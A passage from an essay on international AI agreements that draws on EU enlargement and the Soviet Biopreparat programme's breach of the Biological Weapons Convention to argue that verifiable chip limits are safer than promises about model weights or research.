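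Frank Schimmelfennig described in 2001 how governments can become trapped by their own rhetoric. In the 1990s several members of the European Union, including France, expected to lose money or influence if poorer, formerly communist countries joined. But members had said for decades that their community was open to all of Europe's democracies. Supporters of enlargement reminded them of this, and the reluctant governments couldn't openly refuse without looking hypocritical. Eight formerly communist countries joined in 2004.

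The reluctant governments did limit their losses. Existing members could restrict workers from the new ones for up to seven years, and the new members' farmers initially received only a quarter of the usual direct payments. Andrew Moravcsik and Milada Vachudova argued in 2003 that most existing members expected to benefit from enlargement in the long run. If so, the rhetoric mattered less than Schimmelfennig thought.

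A government that feigned alarm about AI could be held to its words in the same way. Another government could quote Xi's calls for human control when asking Beijing to stop developers from letting models improve themselves unsupervised. The pressure would be weaker than in Europe, where EU members had to keep working together in an organisation whose principles they all claimed to share. "Human control" is also vague enough that a government could say it already complies. A promise that defined the term and set a date, perhaps in Burnham's Manchester Compact, would be harder to evade.

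### When nobody can see the breach

The strongest evidence against relying on entrapment is the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development and stockpiling of such weapons but required no routine inspections. Within about two years Moscow set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that helped hide what became the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

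In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak, but Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons, considered the official story plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team that investigated in Sverdlovsk and showed that the anthrax had drifted downwind from the military site.

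A promise can bind a government only if others can catch it cheating. Soviet diplomats could praise the convention for two decades because nobody could prove that their country was violating it.

Distrust may have contributed to the cheating too. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy director and later moved to the United States, recalled believing that the Americans also had a secret programme. He changed his mind after touring American sites in December 1991. Inspections in the 1970s might have reassured other Soviet scientists, although the Soviet military probably had other reasons to want the weapons.

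The United States lost less by signing the Biological Weapons Convention than the scale of the Soviet deception suggests. Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the convention required the country to give up very little it would otherwise have kept. The threshold rule measures *L* against having no deal, so *L* was small in this case. American AI companies are still racing, so a secret Chinese breach of a joint slowdown would harm the United States much more.

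An AI agreement would combine features of both treaties. Chips, like missiles, are physical objects made in a few factories, and inspectors can count them. A model's weights are more like a culture of anthrax, because one hidden copy is enough to make more. Research on better algorithms can look like ordinary work from the outside, as much of Biopreparat's research did. A government that doubted its rival's sincerity would therefore be safer with a limit on chips than with a promise to delete a dangerous model or stop a line of research.
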